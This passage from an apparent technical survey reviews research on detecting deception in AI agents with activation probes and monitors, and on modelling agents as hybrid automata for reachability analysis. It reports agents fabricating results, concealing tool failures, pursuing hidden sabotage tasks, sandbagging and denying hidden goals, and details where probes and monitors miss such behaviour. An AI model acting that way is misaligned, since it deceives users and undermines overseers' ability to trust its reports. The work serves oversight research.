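Deception could still be modelled as a mode if an agent entered a recognisable condition some time before it misreported. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, looked for such a condition in Qwen3-14B. They gave the model tasks it could not complete as asked because, for instance, a tool was broken or a file did not exist. A run counted as honest if the agent reported the problem and deceptive if it guessed, fabricated a result or otherwise hid the failure. For each run, they averaged the activations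 over the steps before the first one that revealed the outcome. A detector then compared this average with those of 750 honest and 750 deceptive training runs.

The detector's AUROC was 0.894, and it rose slightly to 0.904 when the average left out the last seven steps. The signal was weak at the start of a run. Without retraining, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.51 on the first step and 0.80 on the first ten, but most fell back almost to chance at eleven steps.

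This looks like a state that builds up and lasts, but the detector may instead be recognising situations in which this model tends to fabricate. The model ran at temperature zero, always picking the most probable token, so repeating a task would normally produce the same run. The honest and deceptive runs therefore come largely from different tasks. Li and colleagues discouraged the detector from using differences between their five types of task, but not differences between tasks of the same type. A better test would be to repeat each task at a higher temperature and compare its honest and deceptive runs.

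They also nudged the activations towards the honest average in runs that the detector flagged. Of the 216 runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. Of the 48 that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive. The direction clearly affects behaviour, but a comparison with random nudges of the same size would show how much of the change is specific to honesty.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns against attributing a later report to an earlier commitment, an error it calls "deferred commitment". Because each token is a random draw, an agent may be undecided until late in a run. To measure this directly, Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, kept the first $k$ sentences of a model's reasoning, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception. This share estimates the probability of reaching the failure set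 from that point, so it is a probabilistic counterpart of the backward tube.

The settings included a bluffing game and a used-car sale, where deception is useful but no prompt contains an instruction to deceive. The share often stayed flat for many sentences and then changed sharply at one. The table shows how many runs had a jump of more than 0.3 toward their eventual outcome.

| Model | Deceptive runs with a jump towards deception | Honest runs with a jump towards honesty |
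|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

A guard would describe the runs in which the chance of deception jumps, which typically happens a little over halfway through the reasoning. But in three of the four models, most deceptive runs had no detected jump. Their chance of deception may have been high from the start or risen gradually, and the search may also have missed some jumps because it sampled only about 15 points per run. For GPT-OSS-20B, a guard into honesty would describe far more runs than a guard into deception. The labels are also imperfect, because in a maze game any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model misread the map.

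In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that small disturbances easily end it, and that it occupies smaller regions of activation space than honesty does. They asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. When they forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning, stretches of deceptive answers were shorter than stretches of honest ones. Rewording the question, resampling the answer, or adding noise to the activations also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

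The resampling result is weak evidence that honest states are more stable than deceptive ones. If every dilemma had an 80 per cent chance of an honest answer on each draw, resampling would reverse 80 per cent of the deceptive answers and 20 per cent of the honest ones, even if neither state was more stable. The comparison of stretches is more convincing because it used equal numbers of runs that switched in each direction. However, the models were choosing which action to recommend, which may differ from lying about something they had done.

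Overall, these studies favour modelling deception as a continuous variable, the current chance of a deceptive outcome, which sometimes jumps and sometimes drifts. They do not support a single deception mode with a typical duration.

### One mechanism or several

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why different kinds of deception might not leave the same trace in the activations. If they did, an overseer could use one detector even without a distinct mode. The paper separates conditioned deception from strategic deception. In the conditioned kind, a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without modelling what its owner believes. In the strategic kind, a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds to have separate, specialised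 mechanisms.

They also point out that a pattern in behaviour need not have a single internal cause. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack. Each one results from the program's search for a good move. If a model's lies arise in this way, no probe will detect them all.

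The opposing view is that a language model infers what kind of character is producing the text and continues in that character. A single persona could then produce many kinds of lie and last as long as the model stays in character, which would make it much closer to a mode.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, provide evidence for several mechanisms. They trained probes on pairs of inputs containing the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe had to rely on the effect of the instruction rather than on whether the statement was true.

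Across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC. The layer, the training facts and the tokens each accounted for less than 3 per cent. The default pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets. The best single probe raised this average by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from probes trained on pairs written for particular kinds of deception, raised it by 0.108.

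The larger gain is an optimistic estimate because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on that dataset. In a fairer test, they generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, so matching helps, but unevenly. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may partly detect a shared signal of intent. A few overlapping signals seem more likely than one universal signal or 16 separate ones. The study did not test agents.

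### Persona coordinates and small subspaces

Mahadik and Skapars tested the persona view in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). They had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, then averaged the activations for each character. The main direction of variation among these averages cleanly separated the two groups. Probes using only the first three directions usually transferred to new datasets better than probes on the full activations. The models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

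*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from a larger test. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the three-direction probes transferred worse than ordinary ones, with an average AUROC of 0.639 against 0.732. A single direction from honest to deceptive characters, built from a wider set of roles, reached 0.916. This direction also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma, but not on Qwen.

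Much of this signal may not come from deception. In one dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, and some of those denials are true. A persona direction built for such denials flagged 88 per cent of the lies but also 95 per cent of the honest denials. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with identical wording, the main persona directions did no better on Llama than the best random directions. A direction built from flatterers and critics, with no deceptive characters, transferred best when the denial dataset was left out.

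They also built a direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. Its AUROC on these identically worded replies was 0.793, just above the range for random directions. The method also worked on Mistral, worked by a small margin on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. This approach fits the definition of deception better because it measures the model's knowledge separately from its output.

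Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show that the useful signal can occupy few dimensions. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and false reports about insider trading. Between 8 and 15 of the first 100 principal components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the new data, but finding those components required labelled examples from that data. Selecting components without such examples, by having a language model judge which ones looked general, closed 78 per cent of the gap for the insider-trading reports but only 25 per cent for sandbagging.

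A short state vector in a hybrid automaton could therefore carry a deception signal, but the usual way of choosing the vector, which keeps the directions with the most variance, may discard it. On the two harder datasets, the highest-variance components transferred far worse than the selected ones. A modeller who keeps only high-variance directions should check whether a deception probe still works afterwards.

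### Truth or the prescribed answer

A probe can also score perfectly on its training contexts while measuring something other than its name suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are the same in every example, so the labels don't determine which of the two the probe learns.

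With rivals, the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is $a$, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is exactly $1 - a$. In a Gemma 2 9B model trained to deceive every rival, the probe's AUROC for the truth was 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not mean the model had hidden or lost the truth.

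Jayabahu calls the overlap between the labels "perfect aliasing". It differs from state aliasing, in which two histories share one state vector, because enlarging the vector would not remove it. The remedy is to train on examples where the two labels disagree.

Checking the probe on additional honest conversations would not reveal the problem either. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes had perfect accuracy with allies under the same prompt, but with rivals one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

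The experiment does not show how to build a working lie detector. The successful probe had twice as many training examples, including labelled deceptive contexts that an overseer may not have. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy that the model retained. When a model instead had to work out the value by comparing two numbers, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This is some evidence that the probe can read more than a copy.

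The same ambiguity could affect an agent probe trained only on successful tool calls, where "the deletion succeeded" and "the agent will report success" always agree. Honestly reported failures would not separate the two, so the training set also needs failures that the agent reported as successes. Other confounders are common too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that probes often failed when models played characters with false beliefs, and that they tracked concepts that merely correlated with lying.

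### Knowing falsehoods

Much of the difficulty comes from having to establish intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid this by detecting "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence of belief:

- the context clearly establishes the fact, for example in a tool result;
- the model states the fact when nothing pressures it to say otherwise;
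- its training required it to learn the fact.

The first kind allows labelling from the transcript alone. It covers an agent that reads a failure code and then reports success, but not one that omits information or makes a true but misleading statement.

The FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three quarters of them extend an existing conversation with a follow-up question, such as whether the last answer was accurate. The dataset includes honest and deceptive replies to these questions after both honest and deceptive first answers. "Yes" is therefore true in some transcripts and false in others, which stops a probe from relying on the word.

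The researchers compared four kinds of probe, each using activations from six layers. The last column gives the AUROC for detecting sabotage by the model Kimi K3 on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents pursue hidden side tasks.

| Probe | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages linear probes from several layers at one token | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with small neural networks | 0.94 |
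| EFC | Combines the layers, then uses averages and covariances across tokens | 0.98 |
| Axial | Uses a small transformer with attention across tokens and layers | 0.98 |

On the other larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 of each other.

Hollinsworth and colleagues monitor an agent by adding a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer themselves, once with "No." and once with "Yes.", and use the difference between the probe's two scores. An overseer would have to do this on a copy of the run to keep the question out of the agent's context.

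A language-model judge marked the onset of sabotage, the first step that served the hidden task, and every later step in that run counted as a positive example. The best probe AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, a second benchmark. The strongest monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger when the threshold allowed false positives on only 1 per cent of steps. At that threshold, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps than a monitor running Kimi K3.

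These results do not show that sabotage is a lasting regime in the activations, because the condition being probed lasts by definition. Once an agent has done something the user did not ask for, "No" remains a false answer for the rest of the run, whatever the agent is doing now. The condition is like a predicate in a log, "has pursued another task", except that the probe estimates its value. It is useful in an automaton as a discrete variable that can change only once. In the tests, however, the agents had explicit instructions to pursue the hidden task, so the results may not carry over to an agent that drifts from its instructions without representing that it has done so.

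The hidden-goal tests use falsehoods that cannot be detected from a transcript alone. Eight models were trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Each model answered questions about goals it had and goals it did not have, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. Two others scored 0.81 and 0.83, and one trained to underperform at maths scored 0.63. The last score rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have represented the goal without a reminder. A much simpler measure, the model's own probability of admitting the lie, had a similar median score.

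Results from one of the eight models support treating persona as a mode. The model was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free users does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a single line in the prompt switches the mode, and testing a model in one persona may reveal little about another.

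### Labels from what the agent had observed

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents mislead users without being told to. It puts agents under pressure in everyday tasks across simulated email, shopping and payment applications, using methods such as notices from an authority, corrupted files and limits on queries. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

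An automatic judge compares each report with what the agent had observed by then. The output of code run at turn $t$ counts as known only from turn $t+1$. The judge labels a report as falsification if the record contradicts an explicit claim, as concealment if the agent leaves out an important fact it had observed, and as equivocation if the agent describes a known problem evasively. An honestly reported failure does not count as deception. These labels describe how the report relates to what the agent observed and do not imply intent.

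The judge, a language model called Gemini 3.8 Flash, found deception in none of the 472 runs by Claude Opus 5, 1.7 per cent of runs by GPT-6 Astra and 24.8 per cent of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the nine models tested.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to recognise the labelled behaviour in runs by Gemini models. Gemini's activations are not public, so they replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations. The probes therefore measure how a second model processes the transcript. They cannot detect anything inside Gemini that does not show in the transcript, so in this respect they are closer to a text monitor than to the probes in FIBS.

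The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent. Because there were only 37 deceptive runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 56.8 per cent figure is wide, at about 41 to 71 per cent. A combined detector for all three kinds of deception did worse, with an AUROC of 0.943 and 35.9 per cent caught at the 2 per cent threshold.

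### How many alarms would be right

A false-positive rate of 2 per cent per turn sounds low, but the runs in AgentDecept average 16 turns. If each turn in an honest run has an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the run is

$$1 - 0.98^{16} = 0.28.$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of runs are deceptive. This rate is an assumption, and real ones differ by model and task. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), for example, found rates near zero in most domains for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but much more widespread deception by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 runs would include 100 deceptive ones, and AgentDecept's falsification figures would give these results:

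| False positives per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 of 100 | 1,470 of 9,900 | 1.3% |
| 2% | 57 of 100 | 2,730 of 9,900 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 100 of 100 | 5,540 of 9,900 | 1.8% |

At the middle threshold, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. The strictest threshold would lower that share, because it removes a larger proportion of true alarms than of false ones. The base rate matters much more than the threshold. If 24.8 per cent of runs were deceptive, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro under pressure, about 40 per cent of alarms at the middle threshold would be correct.

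The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, and the reported AUROC helps to show by how much. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of deceptive runs caught against the share of honest runs flagged, so an AUROC of 0.979 leaves an area of 0.021 above the curve. At the middle threshold, the probe misses 43.2 per cent of deceptive runs. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts of 37 and 295 suggest, and the probe flags a fraction $f$ of honest runs at that threshold, the area above the curve is at least $0.432f$, so $f$ is at most 0.049. The rate may be this low because the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or because the turns used to set the threshold were harder than those in the honest test runs.

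With this upper limit on false alarms, about one alarm in ten would be right. For half to be right at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag at most one honest run in 174, or about one honest turn in 2,800 if turns were independent. An overseer should therefore measure false alarms per run, on many more honest runs than AgentDecept's 295. A monitor that just met this standard would flag only one or two of those 295 on average, too few to estimate its false-alarm rate with any precision.

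## Learning the dynamics, guards and resets

A probe score or a regime label describes an agent at one step. Computing where the agent can go next with a hybrid automaton also requires guards, resets and a flow for each mode. Engineers have algorithms that learn all three from recordings, but have mostly tested them on physical systems with one or two variables.

### The usual pipeline

Most of these algorithms work in five steps:

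1. Cut each recording into segments wherever the dynamics change abruptly.
2. Group the segments that seem to share the same dynamics. Each group becomes a mode.
3. Fit a flow to each group, usually by regressing the rate of change on the variables.
4. Fit a guard to each kind of jump, using the states in which it happened.
5. Fit a reset to each kind of jump, using the states just before and just after it.

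Suppose the thermostat's heater switches off at 21.5 degrees. The temperature was rising by 2.85 degrees per time unit and now falls by 2.15, so the algorithm splits the trajectory there. A regression on all the heating segments recovers the flow $5 - 0.1x$. The temperatures at which heating stopped give an estimate of the guard, and the fitted reset leaves the temperature unchanged.

Mistakes in one step carry over to the next. If the algorithm misses a cut, it fits one flow to data from two modes and has no data point for the guard between them.

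### Synthesis with a precision guarantee

*Synthesis of Hybrid Automata with Affine Dynamics from Time-Series Data* (García Soto, Henzinger and Schilling, 2021) presents an algorithm for learning automata with affine flows, which have the form $\dot{x} = Ax + b$. The algorithm takes one recording at a time, so it can update the automaton as new runs arrive.

It first replaces the samples with a continuous curve made of affine pieces. To do this, it finds the longest opening stretch that a single affine flow can reproduce to within a tolerance $\delta$ at every sample, then repeats the search from the end of that stretch.

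Next, the algorithm checks whether the current automaton has a run that stays within a second tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the curve and switches at the same times. To do this, it follows a set of possible states along the curve and discards those that stray too far. If no run fits, it changes the automaton as little as possible. It first tries widening invariants and guards, then adds transitions if that is not enough, and adds a mode only if both fail.

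For every training recording, the finished automaton is guaranteed to have a run that stays within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of all the samples. An automaton that allowed every possible behaviour would also meet this guarantee, so the algorithm keeps its changes small. The guarantee does not cover new recordings. Suppose the thermostat's heater came on at 18.3, 18.6 and 18.9 degrees in the training runs, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The learned guard would run from 18.2 to 19.0 degrees, although the real heater may wait until 18. An analyst could then wrongly "prove" that the room never falls below 18.2 degrees.

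García Soto and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated heater with one variable, a simulated gearbox with two, and three recordings of heart signals. From 100 heater runs with a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it recovered the correct two modes, but with $\varepsilon$ at 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01, it produced 3, 5 and 13. The simulated runs had slightly different dynamics, and a tight tolerance prevents them from sharing a mode. The number of modes therefore depends partly on the tolerance the modeller chooses, much as the number of regimes fitted to activations can depend on the fitting procedure.

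The method would be hard to apply to an agent. Its check tests the corners of the set of possible states, and a box in 40 dimensions has $2^{40}$ corners, or about 1.1 trillion. The method also has no resets, so it cannot represent the jump in activations when a tool result arrives.

### Learning with inputs and resets

*Learning nonlinear hybrid automata from input-output time-series data* (Gurung, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) presents an algorithm for learning automata that can have resets, polynomial flows and external inputs. The algorithm estimates the rate of change at each sample twice, from the samples before it and from the samples after it. A large difference between the two estimates suggests a mode switch, and the algorithm cuts the data there. It then groups the segments by dynamic time warping, which measures the distance between two curves after stretching them in time to match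 as closely as possible.

For each kind of jump, the algorithm collects the last two samples of every segment that ended in that jump. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, to separate the last samples from the second-last ones, and uses this boundary as the guard. To learn the reset, it fits a linear regression that predicts the first sample of the new segment from the last sample of the old one. Users can also add prior knowledge, for instance that a temperature never jumps.

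The algorithm learned each of five systems from 64 simulated runs, and the researchers tested it on another 32. For systems with two output variables, the table gives an average error for each variable.

| System | Samples per run | Error without user knowledge | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 13,000 | 1.8 and 2.1 | 1.8 and 2.1 |
| Two water tanks | 9,300 | 0.9 and 1.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
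| Oscillator | 1,000 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Excitable cell | 50,000 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Engine | 1,000 | 66,000 | 42,000 |

These errors are sums over all matched samples, so the cell's 58.1 is only about 0.001 per sample, while the engine's 42,000 is up to 42 per sample. The learned engine automata had as many as 37 modes and 137 transitions. Because the measure stretches the curves, it partly hides late switches, which would matter a great deal to an overseer.

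The individual results show errors that can also occur when learning a model of an agent. For the ball, the algorithm correctly learned that a bounce reverses the velocity and multiplies it by 0.8, but the guard it learned looks nothing like the true condition that the height is zero or less. At a typical impact speed, the learned guard reduces to a height of at most 0.02, so it works for bounces like those in the training runs but might fail for others. In the tank system, one of the four modes never occurred in training, so the learned automaton lacks it.

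Gurung and colleagues assume that every mode has its own flow. The oscillator has two pairs of modes with identical flows, and the algorithm merged each pair. If an agent has one mode for writing true reports and another for writing false ones, and both have the same dynamics, the algorithm would merge those two modes as well.

### Learners from 2025 and 2026

Gurung and colleagues set several thresholds by hand for each system, including the distance below which two segments count as similar, which ranged from 1 to 560. *Derivative-Agnostic Inference of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for such thresholds. It represents each mode by a formula that predicts the next value from several earlier values and the inputs, and uses these formulas to detect switches and group segments. Using several earlier values could suit agents, since a single activation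 vector often omits relevant history.

*CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a single continuous flow instead of separate modes. It trains a neural network to place the states in a higher-dimensional space where the states before and after each jump lie close together, and learns the flow there at the same time. Similarly, a point that jumps from the right-hand end of a strip to the left would move without jumping if the ends were joined into a ring. CHyLL identifies jumps in the training data by their unusually large change between samples. The learned model can predict a system's path, but it contains no explicit modes, guards or resets for an overseer to inspect.

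*Learning Continuous Neural Representation of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Teng, Liu and Sreenath, 2026) extends this approach to random resets. The method adds variables that determine the outcome of the random draw before the jump. It had the lowest error in all 11 test settings, while an earlier version for deterministic systems failed in nine. The largest test system, a pair of bouncing balls, had eight variables. However, the added variables can retain information about earlier resets. Reachability computations need the Markov property, and the researchers leave fully recovering it to future work.

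*Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) starts from equations for the flows, guards and resets that are known except for some parameters. This suits a robot with known physics, but nobody has such equations for a language model's activations.

### Making switches depend on the state

The switching linear systems that researchers have fitted to activations have fixed switching probabilities instead of guards. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that such a model cannot learn to switch whenever the state enters a certain region.

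If we sampled the thermostat every 0.1 time units and the heater stayed on for 10 steps on average, the fitted model would have a 10 per cent chance of switching it off at each step. About 12 per cent of heating phases would last more than 20 steps. During such a phase, a room that started at 18.5 degrees would pass 24 degrees, although the real one never exceeds 22. A worst-case analysis would be even less useful, because the model allows the heater to stay on indefinitely and the reachable set would therefore extend almost to 50 degrees.

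A recurrent switching linear dynamical system makes the probability depend on the continuous state. For the thermostat, the chance of switching off could be

$$\Pr(q_{t+1} = \text{Off} \mid q_t = \text{On}, x_t) = \sigma(w x_t + r).$$

With $w = 10$ and $r = -215$, this probability is 0.7 per cent at 21 degrees, 50 per cent at 21.5 and 99.3 per cent at 22, so the formula acts as a soft guard. With $K$ regimes, the model makes up to $K - 1$ such yes-or-no decisions in order, dividing the space with flat boundaries.

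Linderman and colleagues tested this on a simulated system that moves round an oval track and switches between four regimes. Both the ordinary and the recurrent model could identify the regimes in recorded data, but only the recurrent one produced realistic laps when used to simulate new runs. A model that labels past steps well can therefore still be wrong about where the system can go, and reachability analysis depends on getting that right. The researchers also applied a recurrent model to 256,103 recorded positions of five basketball players and found 30 regimes that depended on where the players were on the court.

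In one simplified version, the next regime depends only on the continuous state, not on the current regime. This version is easier to plot and interpret, but it cannot represent the thermostat, which may be either heating or cooling at 20 degrees.

To get a true guard, the modeller has to choose a cutoff. If a switch with a probability below 0.1 per cent counts as impossible, the thermostat's guard begins at 20.8 degrees. But a system that spent 1,000 steps just below that temperature would have about a 63 per cent chance of switching at least once. For long runs, the modeller would be safer using a much lower cutoff, or keeping the probabilities and computing the chance of failure.

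Learning a guard also takes many recorded jumps. Suppose an agent has jumped into misreporting 20 times and its state has 40 dimensions. The last two samples before each jump give 40 points. In 40 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate up to 41 points perfectly, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the learned guard is real.

### When the data determine the regimes

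A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. The numbering of regimes is arbitrary, so data can at best determine the regimes up to relabelling. If the continuous state is hidden, its coordinates are arbitrary too. For example, Linderman and colleagues recovered the oval track in rotated form.

Harrasse and colleagues prove that switching linear systems are identifiable when the continuous state is observed. Given the current state, the next state follows a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions, one for each regime. Such a mixture has only one set of components, by a known theorem. The way each component's mean changes with the current state gives that regime's $A$ and $b$. The distribution of three consecutive states then determines the switching probabilities.

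The proof assumes that:

- the number of regimes is known;
- no two regimes have the same dynamics;
- every regime can follow every other with a fixed, positive probability;
- the noise is Gaussian and varies in every direction;
- the influence of the starting regime fades quickly.

The researchers assume that the model has the correct form and that its dynamics are identifiable. They describe these assumptions as idealised and do not claim that language models satisfy them exactly. Agents probably violate several of the theorem's assumptions. True and false reports may have the same dynamics, the harness forbids some transitions, and a run ends instead of continuing through every regime. The theorem also assumes fixed switching probabilities, which rules out guards, so it does not cover the recurrent model.

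Harrasse and colleagues also assume persistence, meaning that a regime is more likely to continue than if the next regime were drawn evenly at random. The identifiability proof does not use this assumption, but persistence makes it much easier to tell which regime is active. In the earlier example, one regime moves the state up by 1 on average and another moves it down by 1, with noise of standard deviation 1. Judging from a single movement gives the wrong regime 16 per cent of the time, while judging from five movements in the same regime reduces this to about 1 per cent. If each step is a sentence and an agent misreports in only one, there is only one movement to judge by. Gurung and colleagues' method of cutting recordings could miss the misreport, because with their settings the method assumes at least nine samples between switches.

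### Counting the parameters

A switching model has one drift matrix $A$ per regime, with $d^2$ coefficients in $d$ dimensions. Four regimes in 40 dimensions have $4 \times 40^2 = 6{,}400$ drift coefficients. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of some small language models, four regimes have about 16.8 million. Adding the offsets, noise covariances and switching probabilities raises the totals to 9,852 and about 25.2 million.

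Carson and Reisizadeh fitted four regimes to written reasoning with some 40,000 transitions. Each transition provides a new value for all 2,048 coordinates, so comparing 40,000 directly with 16.8 million coefficients overstates the problem. It is fairer to count transitions per unknown for one coordinate in one regime. If the regimes are equally common, each has 10,000 transitions. In 40 dimensions, each coordinate has 41 unknowns including the offset, so there are 244 transitions per unknown. In 2,048 dimensions, each coordinate has 2,049 unknowns, so there are fewer than five transitions per unknown.

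Those 40,000 transitions also came from eight language models, and the fitted dynamics transferred poorly between model families. An even split would give each model 5,000 transitions, or 1,250 per regime. That is fewer than the 2,049 unknowns, so infinitely many matrices would fit the data perfectly. Even in 40 dimensions, a regime covering 5 per cent of one model's steps would have 250 transitions, or about six per unknown. Misreporting is likely to be rare in an agent's runs, so the dynamics of misreporting would be the least certain part of the hybrid model.

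Reducing the number of dimensions is necessary, but it can discard the information that distinguishes a true report from a false one. Collecting more runs with failed tool calls would help more than collecting ordinary runs.

### Tool results as resets

When an agent calls a tool, the modeller does not have to learn the guard, because the harness decides what counts as a tool call and logs it. The reset is harder. If $x^-$ is the state before the result arrives and $y$ is the result, the new state is

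$$x^+ = R(x^-, y).$$

The environment chooses $y$, and the state before the call may not predict it. Suppose the agent's state includes a status variable that is 0 after a successful deletion and 1 after a failed one, and that 5 per cent of recorded deletions failed. The learners described above would treat this variable in very different ways:

| Kind of reset | Status after a deletion |
|---|---|
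| Linear regression | About 0.05 |
| Most common recorded value | Always 0 |
| Random reset | 0 with probability 95 per cent, 1 with probability 5 per cent |
| Set of possible results | 0 or 1 |

Linear regression on a status variable predicts a value that the variable never takes. Gurung and colleagues let users specify that a variable takes one of a few fixed values, but their algorithm then always assigns the most common one. The learned automaton would therefore have no failed deletions, and so no false reports about them.

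A random reset can be used to estimate how often something will happen, as long as the tools keep behaving as they did. A worst-case analysis should use the set, because a failing disk or an attacker can make a rare result common. The set has to be fairly specific. If it allows a tool to return any text, the analysis has to include text that persuades the agent to lie, and it may raise an alarm before every call.

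A set learned from past results can also be incomplete. The share of recorded results whose kind has appeared exactly once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next result will be of a new kind. If 30 of 2,000 results were the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 1.5 per cent. An agent that makes 20 calls would then have about a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least one new kind of result. This assumes that future results come from the same sources as past ones, which is no longer true once the agent gets a new tool or reads a web page written to manipulate it.

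A new result can also make the learned guards unreliable by moving the agent's state into a region with no training data. The recurrent model's formula still gives a probability there, and far from the boundary that probability is close to 0 or 1. The most extreme probabilities can therefore occur where there is the least data to support them.

Unlike people who model engines or hearts, modellers of agents can create the data they are missing. They can replay a run up to a tool call, replace the real result with a time-out, a documented error code or a hostile web page, and record what the language model does next. This would give them examples of rare resets without waiting for the failures to happen. The automaton should also have a separate mode for results that fit none of the known kinds, and modellers should assume that any jump is possible from that mode.

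## Computing which states the model can reach

Once a modeller has specified the flows, guards and resets, they can calculate which states the agent can reach. The three main methods are to push whole sets of states forward through the model, to prove that some condition always stays true, and to give each state a number for how close to failure the agent can come from there. All three work on a small example, but each has different problems with a model of a real agent.

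### An interval example

Let $x$ be an invented risk score that changes at every step of an agent's run. A planning step changes it to $0.5x + 0.1 + w$, and a tool step changes it to $0.9x + 0.15 + w$. The disturbance $w$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05 and represents everything these rules don't predict. A score above 0.8 counts as failure. The agent starts in planning with a score between 0 and 0.2, takes one planning step and then takes only tool steps.

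Both rules increase with $x$, so the highest possible score always comes from the highest previous score and the highest $w$. After the planning step, the highest possible score is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25$. The lowest possible score is found in the same way, using the lowest previous score and the lowest $w$.

| After | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Planning step | 0.05 | 0.25 |
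| Tool step 1 | 0.145 | 0.425 |
| Tool step 2 | 0.231 | 0.583 |
| Tool step 3 | 0.307 | 0.724 |
| Tool step 4 | 0.377 | 0.852 |

The score can first cross 0.8, which counts as failure, at the fourth tool step. The first three tool steps are safe from every starting score in the range, whatever the disturbances. If the agent keeps using tools, even the lowest possible score passes 0.8 at the fifteenth tool step, so failure is certain by then.

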